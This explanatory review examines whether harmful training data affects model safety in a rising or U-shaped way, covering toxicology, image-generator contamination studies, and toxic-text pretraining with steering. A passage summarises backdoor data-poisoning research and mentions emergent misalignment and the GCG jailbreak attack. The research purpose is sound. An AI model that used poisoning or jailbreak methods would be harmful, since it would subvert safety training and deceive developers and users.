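# Non-monotonic dose-response relationships between harmful training data and final model safety

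## Background: dose-response curves and training data

A dose-response relationship describes how an effect changes with the amount of its cause. The idea comes from toxicology and pharmacology, where the cause is usually a chemical and the effect is a change in an animal or a person. AI safety researchers now draw dose-response curves for training data, with the amount of harmful material a model learned from on the horizontal axis and how badly the model behaves on the vertical axis. A curve is monotonic if it never changes direction, and non-monotonic otherwise.

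Suppose a developer builds three language models from the same clean text, adding toxic text so that it makes up 0% of the first model's training data, 10% of the second's, and 25% of the third's. All three then go through the same safety training. Which one is safest at the end?

Harm may rise with the share of harmful training data from the start, because a model learns to produce text like the text it was trained on. It may also dip first, because developers release models after safety training, and a model trained on very little toxic text may distinguish it poorly from ordinary text, which could make that training less effective. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this and found that toxic text made untreated models more toxic, but that among models steered away from toxicity, the one trained on 10% toxic text was the least toxic.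 Other experiments find no such dip. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), the share of unsafe pictures from an image generator only rose with the proportion of unsafe training images. Using no harmful data is therefore the right choice if the curve rises from the start, but not if it dips first.

### Pretraining, post-training and the data mixture

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers train a language model. They first collect and clean the data. They then pretrain the model for weeks or months on a very large and varied body of text, from which it learns patterns. The result is a base model, which post-training adapts for use. One common form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs the developer wants and penalises the rest. Post-training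 here also includes steering, the method Li and colleagues used, which doesn't change the trained model but shifts its internal activity while it writes.

A data mixture is the set of sources in a training set and their proportions. Harmful data means the examples that a stated filter or source label marks as toxic, unsafe, wrong or depicting misaligned behaviour. The measured share of harmful data depends on that filter or label, so a training set reported as 0% harmful usually still contains some. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining relies on simple filters that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from particular addresses or pages with explicit profanity. Li and colleagues used web text as their clean source, but they describe even that as only almost free of toxicity.

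### Dose and response

The response is the model's measured unsafe behaviour, with higher numbers meaning worse behaviour. To measure it, researchers give the model a fixed list of prompts and have people or an automatic classifier mark each answer. Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets and used a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 100. Other tests count how often a model goes along with a harmful request. A response means little unless the researcher also reports which test was used and at what point in training. For example, the same set of models gave a rising curve before steering and a U-shaped one after it.

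Dose is harder to define because the word could refer to at least three quantities: the proportion of harmful examples, their count, and the exposure, which is the number of times the model is trained on a harmful example. If 500 of the 10,000 examples in a fine-tuning set are harmful, the proportion is 5% and the count is 500. One pass over the set gives an exposure of 500. Three passes raise the exposure to 1,500 without changing the proportion or the count. The number of passes is the repetition. Adding 10,000 clean examples and training for one pass halves the original proportion to 2.5%, but the count and exposure are both 500.

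In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), the researchers wanted 500 million tokens (word fragments) of safety-related text but had only 219 million, so training went over the same text about 2.3 times. To test whether the repetition caused their result, they retrained with a single pass. Most of the effect remained on the tests that did not overlap with the training text. That text was meant to make the model safer, but the same ambiguity about repetition arises with harmful data.

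### What the curves look like

The numbers below are invented. They show how many unsafe answers per 100 prompts models would give after training on five proportions of harmful data, under four possible dose-response relationships.

| Harmful data | Steady rise | Threshold | Saturation | U shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 15 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 10% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
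| 15% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 20% | 30 | 30 | 25 | 30 |

In the threshold column, harmful data has an effect only above 5%. In the saturation column, the response rises and then levels off, with no increase from 15% to 20%. In the last column, the response falls before it rises. The best of the five models there is the one with 5% harmful data, so 5% is the optimal proportion.

Suppose the experimenter trains only three models, at 0%, 10% and 15%. All four columns give 10, 20 and 25 unsafe answers at these doses. No statistical method can tell the columns apart from this data, because they differ only at 5% and 20%. A straight line fits all three points exactly and predicts 15 unsafe answers at 5%. If the true curve is U-shaped, that prediction is three times too high, and the experimenter never trains the best model. The line also predicts 30 unsafe answers at 20%, which is wrong if the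 response saturates.

Real data would also be noisier than the threshold column. If a model's true rate is 10 unsafe answers per 100 prompts, the count in a 100-prompt test will typically vary by about three in either direction by chance, so a real rise from 10 to 12 would be hard to detect. An experimenter who sees no difference at a dose of 5% has therefore not shown that the dose has no effect, only that the test didn't detect one.

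The usual definition of non-monotonicity comes from toxicology. Vandenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Hormones and endocrine-disrupting chemicals*, call a curve non-monotonic if its slope changes sign somewhere within the range of doses examined. Equivalently, if m(d) is the true average response at dose d, the curve is non-monotonic when there are doses a < b < c such that m(b) is lower than both m(a) and m(c) (a dip) or higher than both (a peak). Threshold and saturating curves are monotonic because their slopes go to zero but never change sign. The classification also depends on the range of doses, so someone who tested the U-shaped column only from 5% upwards would correctly report a monotonic curve.

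Nobody observes m(d) directly. In *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), More, Benford and colleagues (2021) adopt the definition but point out that it does not cover how to establish non-monotonicity from empirical data. Suppose that harmful data has no effect, and that an experimenter takes one noisy reading at each of five doses. Five different readings can fall in 120 equally likely orders, only two of which rise or fall steadily. Applying the definition literally to the readings would therefore show a change of direction about 98% of the time. More and colleagues add that monotonic and non-monotonic curves often fit the same toxicity data about equally well, and EFSA has a procedure for such cases.

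### Why toxicologists care about curves that turn

Toxicologists often sum up their field with "the dose makes the poison," a paraphrase of the sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus. Regulators rely on this principle when they test high doses, where effects are easy to see, and extrapolate to lower doses. As *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* points out, this reasoning holds only if the dose-response curve is monotonic.

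The OECD's *Repeated Dose 90-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2018), a guideline for testing chemicals, calls for at least three doses and an untreated control group, with at least 20 animals at each dose. The laboratory picks a top dose that should cause toxicity short of death or severe suffering, then lowers the dose, typically by a factor of two to four at each step. With three doses, the lowest is therefore usually between a quarter and a sixteenth of the top dose. The aim is for the lowest dose to produce no observed adverse effect, and regulators can use that level when they set a safe exposure for people.

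A study will miss a turn in the curve that falls below its lowest tested dose. Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues (2015), in *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors*, warn that extrapolating from high doses may not work for setting safe levels when the curve is non-monotonic. They also treat a study with three or fewer dose groups, counting the control, as inconclusive about the curve's shape. The minimum OECD design has four groups, including the control.

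Most of the argument has been about endocrine disruptors, chemicals such as bisphenol A that interfere with the body's hormones. Their curves could plausibly change direction if a chemical acts on one receptor at low doses and on a second receptor with the opposite effect at higher doses, or if the body reduces its own hormone production as the dose rises. Vandenberg and colleagues concluded that non-monotonic responses are remarkably common for hormones and these chemicals. Lagarde and colleagues scored 148 reported cases and rated 82 of them as having moderate to high plausibility. However, they had searched for studies that reported non-monotonic curves, so their count doesn't measure how common the curves are among chemicals in general. The dispute is still open. *Implications of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals for Human Health* reports disagreement over whether the evidence is consistent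 enough, and calls for caution that takes account of the specific chemical, tissue and outcome.

Hormesis, a related and more contentious idea, is a beneficial effect at low dose from something that does harm at high dose. Cook and Calabrese (2006), in *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health*, argue that it appears to be more common than the dose-response curves regulators now assume, such as the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose carries some risk and the risk grows in proportion. Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2006), in *Hormesis*, quote Cook and Calabrese as accepting that their approach would make cancer risk values about 100 to 200 times higher than those in use. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, describes a similar low-dose argument in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping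 a rule, based on the linear no-threshold model, that requires operators to keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable.

The main public-health objection would stand even if hormesis were real. Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions*, observe that a regulator who wants people to benefit has to hold exposure at a particular level, whereas an ordinary standard only has to keep it below a limit. The beneficial range is narrow, and people can't be kept within it. Relative to body weight, children breathe three times as much air as adults and drink up to seven times as much water. People also differ in susceptibility and are exposed to many other chemicals that act on the same tissues. A single substance also has several effects at once. In one rat study, low doses of cadmium were associated with a statistically non-significant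 decrease in testicular tumours and a significant increase in prostate tumours.

Some of the evidence for hormesis is also weaker than it looks. Under one criterion in an influential survey, a series of low doses could qualify as hormetic if each response was at least 10% below the control. Thayer and colleagues note that a fall from 20 cases in 100 to 18 in 100 would count as a 10% reduction. They also criticize a dioxin study in which some kinds of tumour became more common with dose and others less common. The curve for total tumours changed direction only because it summed the curves for individual kinds, none of which changed direction.

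### What carries over to training runs

The dioxin example applies directly to AI models because an overall safety score usually combines several kinds of bad behaviour. If harmful data makes a model less likely to insult people and more likely to give dangerous advice, the average of the two can be U-shaped even though each changes in only one direction. Researchers who find a U in a combined score should check each behaviour separately before trying to explain the curve.

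The objection about the narrow window only partly applies to training data, because a developer can know and control the proportion of harmful data, for example by holding it at 10%, which no regulator can do with pollutants in the air. But the point about multiple effects still holds, and so does a version of the point about susceptibility. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the benefit appeared after steering, so anyone who used the base model without steering would get a more toxic model without the benefit.

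Biological mechanisms such as receptors and hormonal feedback are no reason to expect a U-shaped curve in a language model, so any explanation has to come from how models learn. Thayer and colleagues argue that even in toxicology, the word "hormesis" is justified only where researchers understand the process behind the curve. By that standard, "U-shaped" is the better term for results from training experiments because it describes the curve without implying a cause.

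Training experiments control the dose better than animal studies do, because a model is trained on exactly the examples its designer chose, while a rat may eat less of a feed that tastes odd. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, and varied the fraction of questions given the harmful answer. Each larger dose contained all the harmful answers of the smaller ones. The study trained Qwen, an open model, at eleven doses from 0% to 100%, far more than a typical animal study uses.

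They retrained Qwen with a new seed, the random number that makes otherwise identical runs come out differently, at only two of those eleven doses. A training run corresponds to one animal, and asking the resulting model thousands of questions is like measuring the same rat thousands of times. It pins down that model's behaviour but doesn't show how much the next run would differ. The OECD guideline calls for 20 animals per dose, while Li and colleagues had two runs per dose. Each run took up to 12 hours on 16 high-end chips, for a model of about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so nobody is going to build a dozen of them to draw one curve.

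## What counts as the dose, and what changes along with it

Raising the proportion of harmful data in a training set lowers the proportion of everything else, because the proportions have to add up to one. If harmful data goes from 5% to 10%, the rest goes from 95% to 90%. A toxicologist can mostly avoid this problem, since putting more of a chemical into a rat's feed leaves the rest of the diet almost unchanged. An experimenter can keep all the clean data by making the training set bigger, but then either training takes longer or the model sees each example fewer times.

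Let U be the number of harmful examples, N the size of the training set and p the harmful proportion. Then

U = Np

so changing any one of the three changes at least one of the others. Exposure also depends on the length of training. If training shows the model T examples in total, counting repeats, it passes over the data T/N times, and the exposure to harmful examples is pT.

### Replacing and adding

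An experimenter can raise p by replacing clean examples with harmful ones, which keeps N fixed (a replace design), or by adding harmful examples to the full clean set (an add design). The add design needs pC/(1 − p) harmful examples to reach a proportion p from C clean ones. In the table, both designs start from 100,000 clean examples.

| Harmful data | Replace: clean | Replace: harmful | Add: clean | Add: harmful | Add: total |
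| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 11,111 | 111,111 |
| 25% | 75,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 33,333 | 133,333 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

If the 50% model turns out less safe than the 0% model in the replace design, the cause could be the harmful data or the loss of half the clean data. The add design keeps all the clean data, but with a single pass over the data, the 50% model trains for twice as long. Li and colleagues added toxic text to a fixed body of clean text, so models given more toxic text also trained on more text overall. Training another model with the same amount of added text, all of it clean, would show how much the length matters.

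Many experimenters fix the number of training steps instead. Adding harmful data then doesn't lengthen the run, but it reduces how much clean data the model sees, because clean exposure is (1 − p)T in both designs. Adding is therefore equivalent to replacing in terms of exposure. The designs differ only in how many distinct examples they use and how often training repeats them.

### Separating proportion from count in an image generator

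*No Safe Dose* used training sets designed to separate these quantities. It started with 7.94 million captioned, computer-generated images, of which a classifier flagged 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. It built seven training sets from these images and trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on each. Every run lasted 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million image views, regardless of dataset size. Each trained model then generated images from 10,000 prompts, and the classifier judged them. The passes column below is 25.6 million divided by the number of training images.

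| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, counting copies | Passes | Unsafe outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 3.3 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 3.2 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 3.1 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 3.0 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 26 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 256 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26 | 26.2% |

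On the four large datasets, the curve rises and then levels off. Going from 0% to 1.2% adds 4 points, while going from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one.

The three models at 1.2% had the same proportion of unsafe images but different numbers of them, so comparing the models tests which of the two sets the level. The models trained on 1 million and 7.94 million images had rates of 21.5% and 20.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first had an eighth as many distinct unsafe images in its training data, so it should have been clearly safer if the count were what mattered. The model trained on 100,000 images had the fewest distinct unsafe images but a significantly higher rate, 23.5%. The researchers suspect that so small a dataset lacks diversity and makes the model worse in general. Training also went over each of its images about 256 times.

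The opposite comparison holds the count fixed. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced 20.6% unsafe outputs when mixed into 7.94 million images and 26.2% when mixed into one million, so the count can't be the whole explanation. But this comparison doesn't isolate the proportion, because training makes about 26 passes over the smaller dataset and about three over the larger one. Exposure to unsafe images therefore also rose eightfold, from roughly 310,000 views to 2.5 million. In all seven runs, exposure equals the proportion p times 25.6 million, so no comparison among them can separate the two. The researchers list this as a limitation.

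They therefore trained another model at 0.6% and continued to 200,000 steps, which doubled its exposure without changing the proportion. Its unsafe rate barely moved, from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the proportion to 1.2% at 100,000 steps added 1.6 points, and raising it to 9.6% added 7.0. I think this is decent evidence that proportion matters more than exposure, though weaker than the other comparisons. The experiment used one seed, and each rate, measured on 4,000 prompts, has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the 1.6-point rise is less than twice its own standard error. The 7-point rise is much clearer, but that model also had 16 times the exposure, and the longer run only tested a doubling.

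The researchers also acknowledge duplication as a limitation. They had only 96,000 unsafe images, so they filled out the large 5% and 9.6% datasets with copies, drawn in equal numbers from nine categories of harm. Self-harm made up about 0.2% of the unsafe images, or roughly 190 pictures, so the 9.6% dataset needed some 81,000 copies from that category, or over 400 of each picture. Weapons fell from 37.5% of the unsafe data to about 14%. The high-dose datasets therefore differ from the 1.2% dataset in their duplication and mix of harms as well as in their proportion of unsafe images. The million-image dataset at 9.6% has the original mix and no copies, and its result is almost the same (26.2% against 26.4%), so the copying probably didn't distort the overall rate much.

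The gap between 0% and 1.2% also remained after retraining both models with four more seeds. Across all five seeds, the clean (0%) models averaged 17.7% and the 1.2% models averaged 21.8%. Individual clean models' averages ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, while those of the 1.2% models ranged only from 21.6% to 22.0%. The 4.1-point gap has a standard error of about 0.9 points if each training run counts as one observation. These figures are approximate because, in each of the two published grids of results, the first row and first column contain the same five numbers, which looks like a mistake.

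### The floor at 0%, and what else moves the response

A model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. To test whether the classifier had missed some unsafe images, the researchers removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged. This discarded another 14.7% of the data but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Training on real web photographs that had passed the original classifier raised the rate to 23.1%. Replacing the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator, with one designed for safety lowered it to 9.6%. Models with a nominal dose of zero therefore ranged from 9.6% to 23.1%, a wider spread than the 16.6% to 26.4% produced by changing the dose. The researchers think the image generator can compose unsafe pictures from parts it learned from safe ones.

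The choice of prompts matters even more. A tenth of the test prompts were ordinary requests, and at every dose about 1% of the outputs for these were unsafe. The other 90% were adversarial prompts, which try to elicit unsafe pictures, and their unsafe rate rose from 18.3% at a dose of 0% to 29.2% at 9.6%. The headline figures combine both groups. If half the prompts had been ordinary, the same models would have scored about 10% and 15% overall. With only 1,000 ordinary prompts, a rise from 1% to 2% would have been hard to detect, so the data don't quite support a claim of "no effect on ordinary users".

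The combined rate also hides differences between harms. Weapons were the largest category of unsafe training images, but at 1.2% contamination they added only 0.8 points to the unsafe rate, while nudity added 1.8. Three categories fell between 0% and 1.2% contamination before rising at the higher doses: hateful images from 57 to 45 in 10,000, self-harm from 23 to 18, and disasters from 140 to 131. Chance alone could easily produce dips of that size, so they aren't evidence of a U shape, but readers might overinterpret a safer-looking result at low dose in a rare category.

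Further training changed the picture again. The researchers fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive images, all of which four classifiers had labelled safe. Every model became less safe afterwards. These are the results for the four large datasets:

| Unsafe share in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
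| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Among these four models, the cleanest lost the most, 8.7 points, though the 100,000-image model, which is not one of the four, lost 9.6. The benefit of removing the original 1.2% of unsafe images shrank from 4 points to 1.3. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the model better at producing realistic pictures of all kinds, including unsafe ones. The fine-tuning was for appearance and had no safety objective, so the result doesn't show whether harmful pretraining data could make later safety training work better.

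Model size made little difference over the small range they tried. A model with 3.6 billion parameters produced 16.3% unsafe outputs at a dose of 0% and 19.7% at 1.2%, close to the smaller model's 16.6% and 20.6%. Two doses aren't enough to tell whether the rest of the curve keeps its shape for the larger model. They also acknowledge as limitations that they tested few dataset sizes, used only one architecture family, and tried no reinforcement learning.

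### The fitted curve

To summarise the seven results, the researchers fitted a Hill curve, which pharmacologists use for responses that level off:

q(p) = q₀ + A × pⁿ / (Eⁿ + pⁿ)

Here q₀ is the response at zero dose, A is the most the dose can add, E is the dose that gives half of A, and n sets how steeply the curve climbs. The fitted values are q₀ = 16.6%, A = 10.6 points, E = 1.2% and n = 1.16. The curve therefore approaches a ceiling of about 27%, and half of the possible increase occurs by 1.2%, the proportion in the original dataset. The curve's R² is 0.94, against 0.70 for a straight line.

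I wouldn't rely on the value of E. The curve ignores dataset size, so it gives a single value for the three models at 1.2%, whose rates are 20.6%, 21.5% and 23.5%. That value is 21.9%, which is their average and is 1.3 points above the rate for the full-size model. The highest rate comes from the 100,000-image model, and the researchers attribute that result to too little data. A Hill curve fitted only to the four large datasets has E at about 1.6% and n at about 1.6. It fits them perfectly, but that isn't evidence for the curve because it has four parameters and only four points to fit.

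The researchers trained the million-image model at 9.6% last and treat it as a check on the curve, which predicted 26.3%. It is a good check that dataset size matters little at that proportion, but a weaker check on the curve's shape, because they already had another model at 9.6%.

A Hill curve with a positive A can only rise, so even a good fit isn't evidence against a dip. The model at 0.6% provides better evidence. Its result on the same 4,000 prompts was 18.4%, which is between the 15.6% at 0% and the 20.0% at 1.2%.

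### When the count matters instead

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do. A nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The harmful proportion therefore fell more than 20-fold with little change in the response.

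Larger models might learn more from each document, which could cancel out the dilution of the poisoned ones. To check, Souly and colleagues trained their two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the result again depended on the number of poisoned documents. The same held in fine-tuning, where a hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect. Their measure is the number of poisoned documents the model has seen so far, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of exposure. They also tested only a narrow set of backdoors, and didn't test whether any would survive realistic safety training.

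I think both results can be right, because the image study measured a broad tendency, while Souly and colleagues measured a rare behaviour tied to a trigger. A model learns to imitate its training data, so one hypothesis that could explain the difference is that, for any kind of prompt, the model behaves harmfully about as often as the training examples of that kind do.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are harmful but otherwise look like the rest. Adding 90,000 clean examples cuts the harmful share from 10% to 1%, and the model should become safer. Now suppose the 1,000 harmful examples all contain a rare phrase that appears nowhere else. Adding 90,000 clean examples without the phrase doesn't contradict the link between the phrase and harmful behavior, so whether the model has enough examples to learn that link depends on the number of harmful examples rather than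 their share.

This would also help explain why, in the image study, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe when only 1.2% of all its training images were. The researchers describe this as a 17-fold amplification. But nine-tenths of the test prompts were adversarial, and among training images with captions resembling those prompts, the unsafe share was presumably much higher than 1.2%.

Some evidence from other experiments fits the simple account above. In *SilentCall* (2026), the number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned a triggered behaviour, and the balance with benign data determined whether the behaviour spread to ordinary prompts. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) is an exception, since adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples can strengthen their effect. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the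 broadest response, how well a model predicts clean text. When they corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and kept the total amount fixed, the relative loss of quality followed a power law, roughly Cεᵃ. They explicitly contrast this with work on backdoors. The proportion alone still isn't enough to predict the damage, because C and a both change with model size and over the course of training.

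In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of the proportion and the number of harmful examples in fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned language models on datasets of 50, 100 and 200 examples, with harmful proportions from 0% to 100%, and scored each model on how its weights had changed. The proportion alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in the score, while the number of harmful examples alone explained 61% to 76%.

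There are two problems with this result. Every run used 100 steps of 16 examples, so exposure to harmful examples was always 1,600 times their proportion, and the experiment can't separate exposure from proportion any better than the seven image models can. The score is also a kind of proportion, since it divides the harmful component of the weight change by the sum of the harmful and non-harmful components, so it's not surprising that it follows the harmful share of the data. Bao and colleagues found that the score is associated with how often attacks on the model succeed, but they didn't directly compare the effects of proportion and count on behaviour.

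In another experiment, they trained pairs of models on identical harmful requests, with compliant answers for one model and refusals for the other. The score rose with more compliant answers and generally fell with more refusals. A filter that flags any example containing a harmful request would miss this difference, because it would give both models in a pair the same dose.

### Repetition and timing

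When harmful data is scarce, an experimenter who wants a higher dose has to repeat examples, as the image researchers did. A change in the model's behavior might then come from the harmful content or from the repetition.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* addresses this with a single-pass control for text meant to make a model safer. The researchers inserted the text at the end of pretraining and measured how much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests the model lost during later training on preferred answers. The figures are the percentage points of refusal lost on three tests, so lower is better.

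| Test | Ordinary web text | Safety text, 2.3 passes | Safety text, one pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 11.8 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| XSTest | 51.2 | 35.7 | 35.3 |
| BeaverTails | 35.3 | 28.0 | 30.1 |

A single pass kept about 85% of the benefit on AdvBench, all of it on XSTest, and about 70% on BeaverTails, whose prompts overlap with the safety text. It also shortened this stage of training from 500 million tokens to 219 million, so repetition, exposure and length changed together. Because the outcome changed little, none of the three seems to have mattered much, unless their effects cancelled out. But two or three passes is mild repetition, so the result may not hold for a dataset with hundreds of copies of the same picture. It also doesn't show how the downside of repetition changes with the training budget.

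The same researchers found that a fixed amount of text loses its effect in a model that has already trained on much more. Their 500 million tokens preserved 9.1 points of refusal when they amounted to about 1% of the previous training. The benefit was 3.0 points at 0.1%, with wide variation between seeds, and about 0.5 at 0.01%. This looks like dilution, which the hypothesis about broad tendencies would predict, but the models also differed in how far their training had progressed. The most heavily trained ones already refused almost everything on AdvBench, which left little room for a benefit on that test. To check, the researchers returned to the earliest model and reduced the amount of safety text instead. They still found a clear effect with 50 million tokens, but almost none with 5 million.

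Timing matters too, and none of the usual measures of dose includes it. In another control, the researchers trained two sets of models on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders, so the proportion, count and exposure were identical. Later training removed 2.6 points of refusal on AdvBench and 34.8 on XSTest when the safety text came last, compared with 12.7 and 50.7 when it came first.

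### Harmful examples are not interchangeable

Measuring the dose by counting harmful examples gives each one equal weight. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether equal weighting is reasonable for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers. Another model rated about 45% of the answers as misaligned.

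They then estimated how much each example had contributed. Roughly, they compared the direction in which training on that example pushes the model's weights with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. This estimate could easily be wrong, so they checked it by retraining on different selections of examples, with 12 runs per selection.

Training on one 5% selection of the bad advice, about 300 examples, gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%. Training on a different selection of the same size, also 100% harmful, gave about 20%.

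Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate, and removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, so including those 1,200 or so harmful examples made the model safer, even though the mixture never contained any clean data. The result was almost the same when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training updates constant, so shorter training doesn't explain it.

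The examples at the two ends of the ranking suggest a reason. One of the most influential advises a job applicant to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer who asked for an advanced one. The second answer is unhelpful but close to ordinary advice, and perhaps training on many answers like it moves the model back towards normal behaviour. Paulo and colleagues did find that the influential examples tend to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate, and they say they have no convincing explanation.

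The way examples are selected can therefore make the curve change direction on its own. Training on 1% of the bad advice had little effect, while training on the most influential 5% gave a higher misalignment rate than training on the full dataset. If the most influential examples were added first, misalignment would rise and then fall as the count grew. Drawing examples at random would remove most of this effect, but perhaps not all, because a random 5% also gave a slightly higher rate than the full dataset.

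Giving each example a weight and adding up the weights would measure dose better, but the weights depend on the model. The examples' influence rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between two seeds of the same model. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for careers and education.

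## Harmful pretraining data that makes later safety training work better

The safety of a final model depends on its base model and on how much post-training improves it. Let b(p) be the base model's unsafe behaviour when harmful data makes up a proportion p of its pretraining data, and let r(p) be how much of that behaviour post-training removes. The final model's unsafe behaviour is then

f(p) = b(p) − r(p)

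Harmful data usually raises b. If post-training removed the same amount from every model, f would rise as much as b. For f to fall, harmful data has to make post-training work better, increasing r by more than it increases b.

### Steering models away from toxicity

Li and colleagues tested this with Olmo-1B, an open language model. They used C4, a filtered collection of web pages, as clean text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions, as toxic text. Every model got the same amount of C4, plus enough 4chan text to reach a dose of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%. The training sets ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained models with two seeds at each dose, for a total of 12 runs.

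Li and colleagues' main safety method was inference-time intervention, a form of steering that acts on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the one the model is processing. Olmo-1B has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. The method first records each head's activity as a list of numbers while the model processes toxic and non-toxic text. It then fits a simple linear classifier, called a probe, that uses those numbers to distinguish the two kinds of text. The probe supplies a direction v that points towards toxicity. While the model generates text, the method replaces the activity x of the chosen heads with x − sv, where s sets the steering strength. Li and colleagues always steered 30 heads and tried three strengths.

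They measured toxicity on prompts from Toxigen, which contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, which contains unfinished sentences that an older model tends to complete with toxic text. They also measured language-modelling loss on ordinary web text, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to each actual next token. A rise in loss means that steering has damaged the model's general language ability.

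Without steering, toxicity rose as the dose increased from 0% to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the dose reached 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. This table compares the clean model with the 10% model. In the prompting row, the model received only an instruction to be respectful.

| Safety method | Toxigen, 0% | Toxigen, 10% | RealToxicity, 0% | RealToxicity, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
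| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Weak steering lowered the clean model's Toxigen score by 5 points and the 10% model's by 33. The 10% model therefore went from 8 points above the clean model to 20 points below it. On RealToxicityPrompts, it went from 15 points above the clean model to only 5 points below it.

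Comparing the two models along a row can mislead, because the same strength setting doesn't damage them equally. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the 10% model's by 0.61. The second increase is large, equivalent to going from choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 25. It is fairer to compare settings with similar losses, such as strong steering of the clean model (2.88) and medium steering of the 10% model (2.85). In that comparison, the 10% model still does much better on Toxigen, 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, 14.3 against 13.3. At similar losses, the benefit of toxic data is clear on Toxigen and modest or absent on RealToxicityPrompts. The exception is prompting, where the losses are equal and the 10% model does better on both tests.

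Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for text that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. That gap of 15 requests is only about one and a half times its standard error. Strong steering also damaged the 10% model's language more than any other setting did, which could make harmful answers less coherent and so less likely to count as successes.

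### Fine-tuning and preference training

Most developers don't use steering to make models safe, so Li and colleagues also tried two standard methods. One was supervised fine-tuning on general collections of instructions and answers. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

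| Toxic text | Fine-tuning: Toxigen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicity | Fine-tuning: loss | DPO: Toxigen | DPO: RealToxicity | DPO: loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
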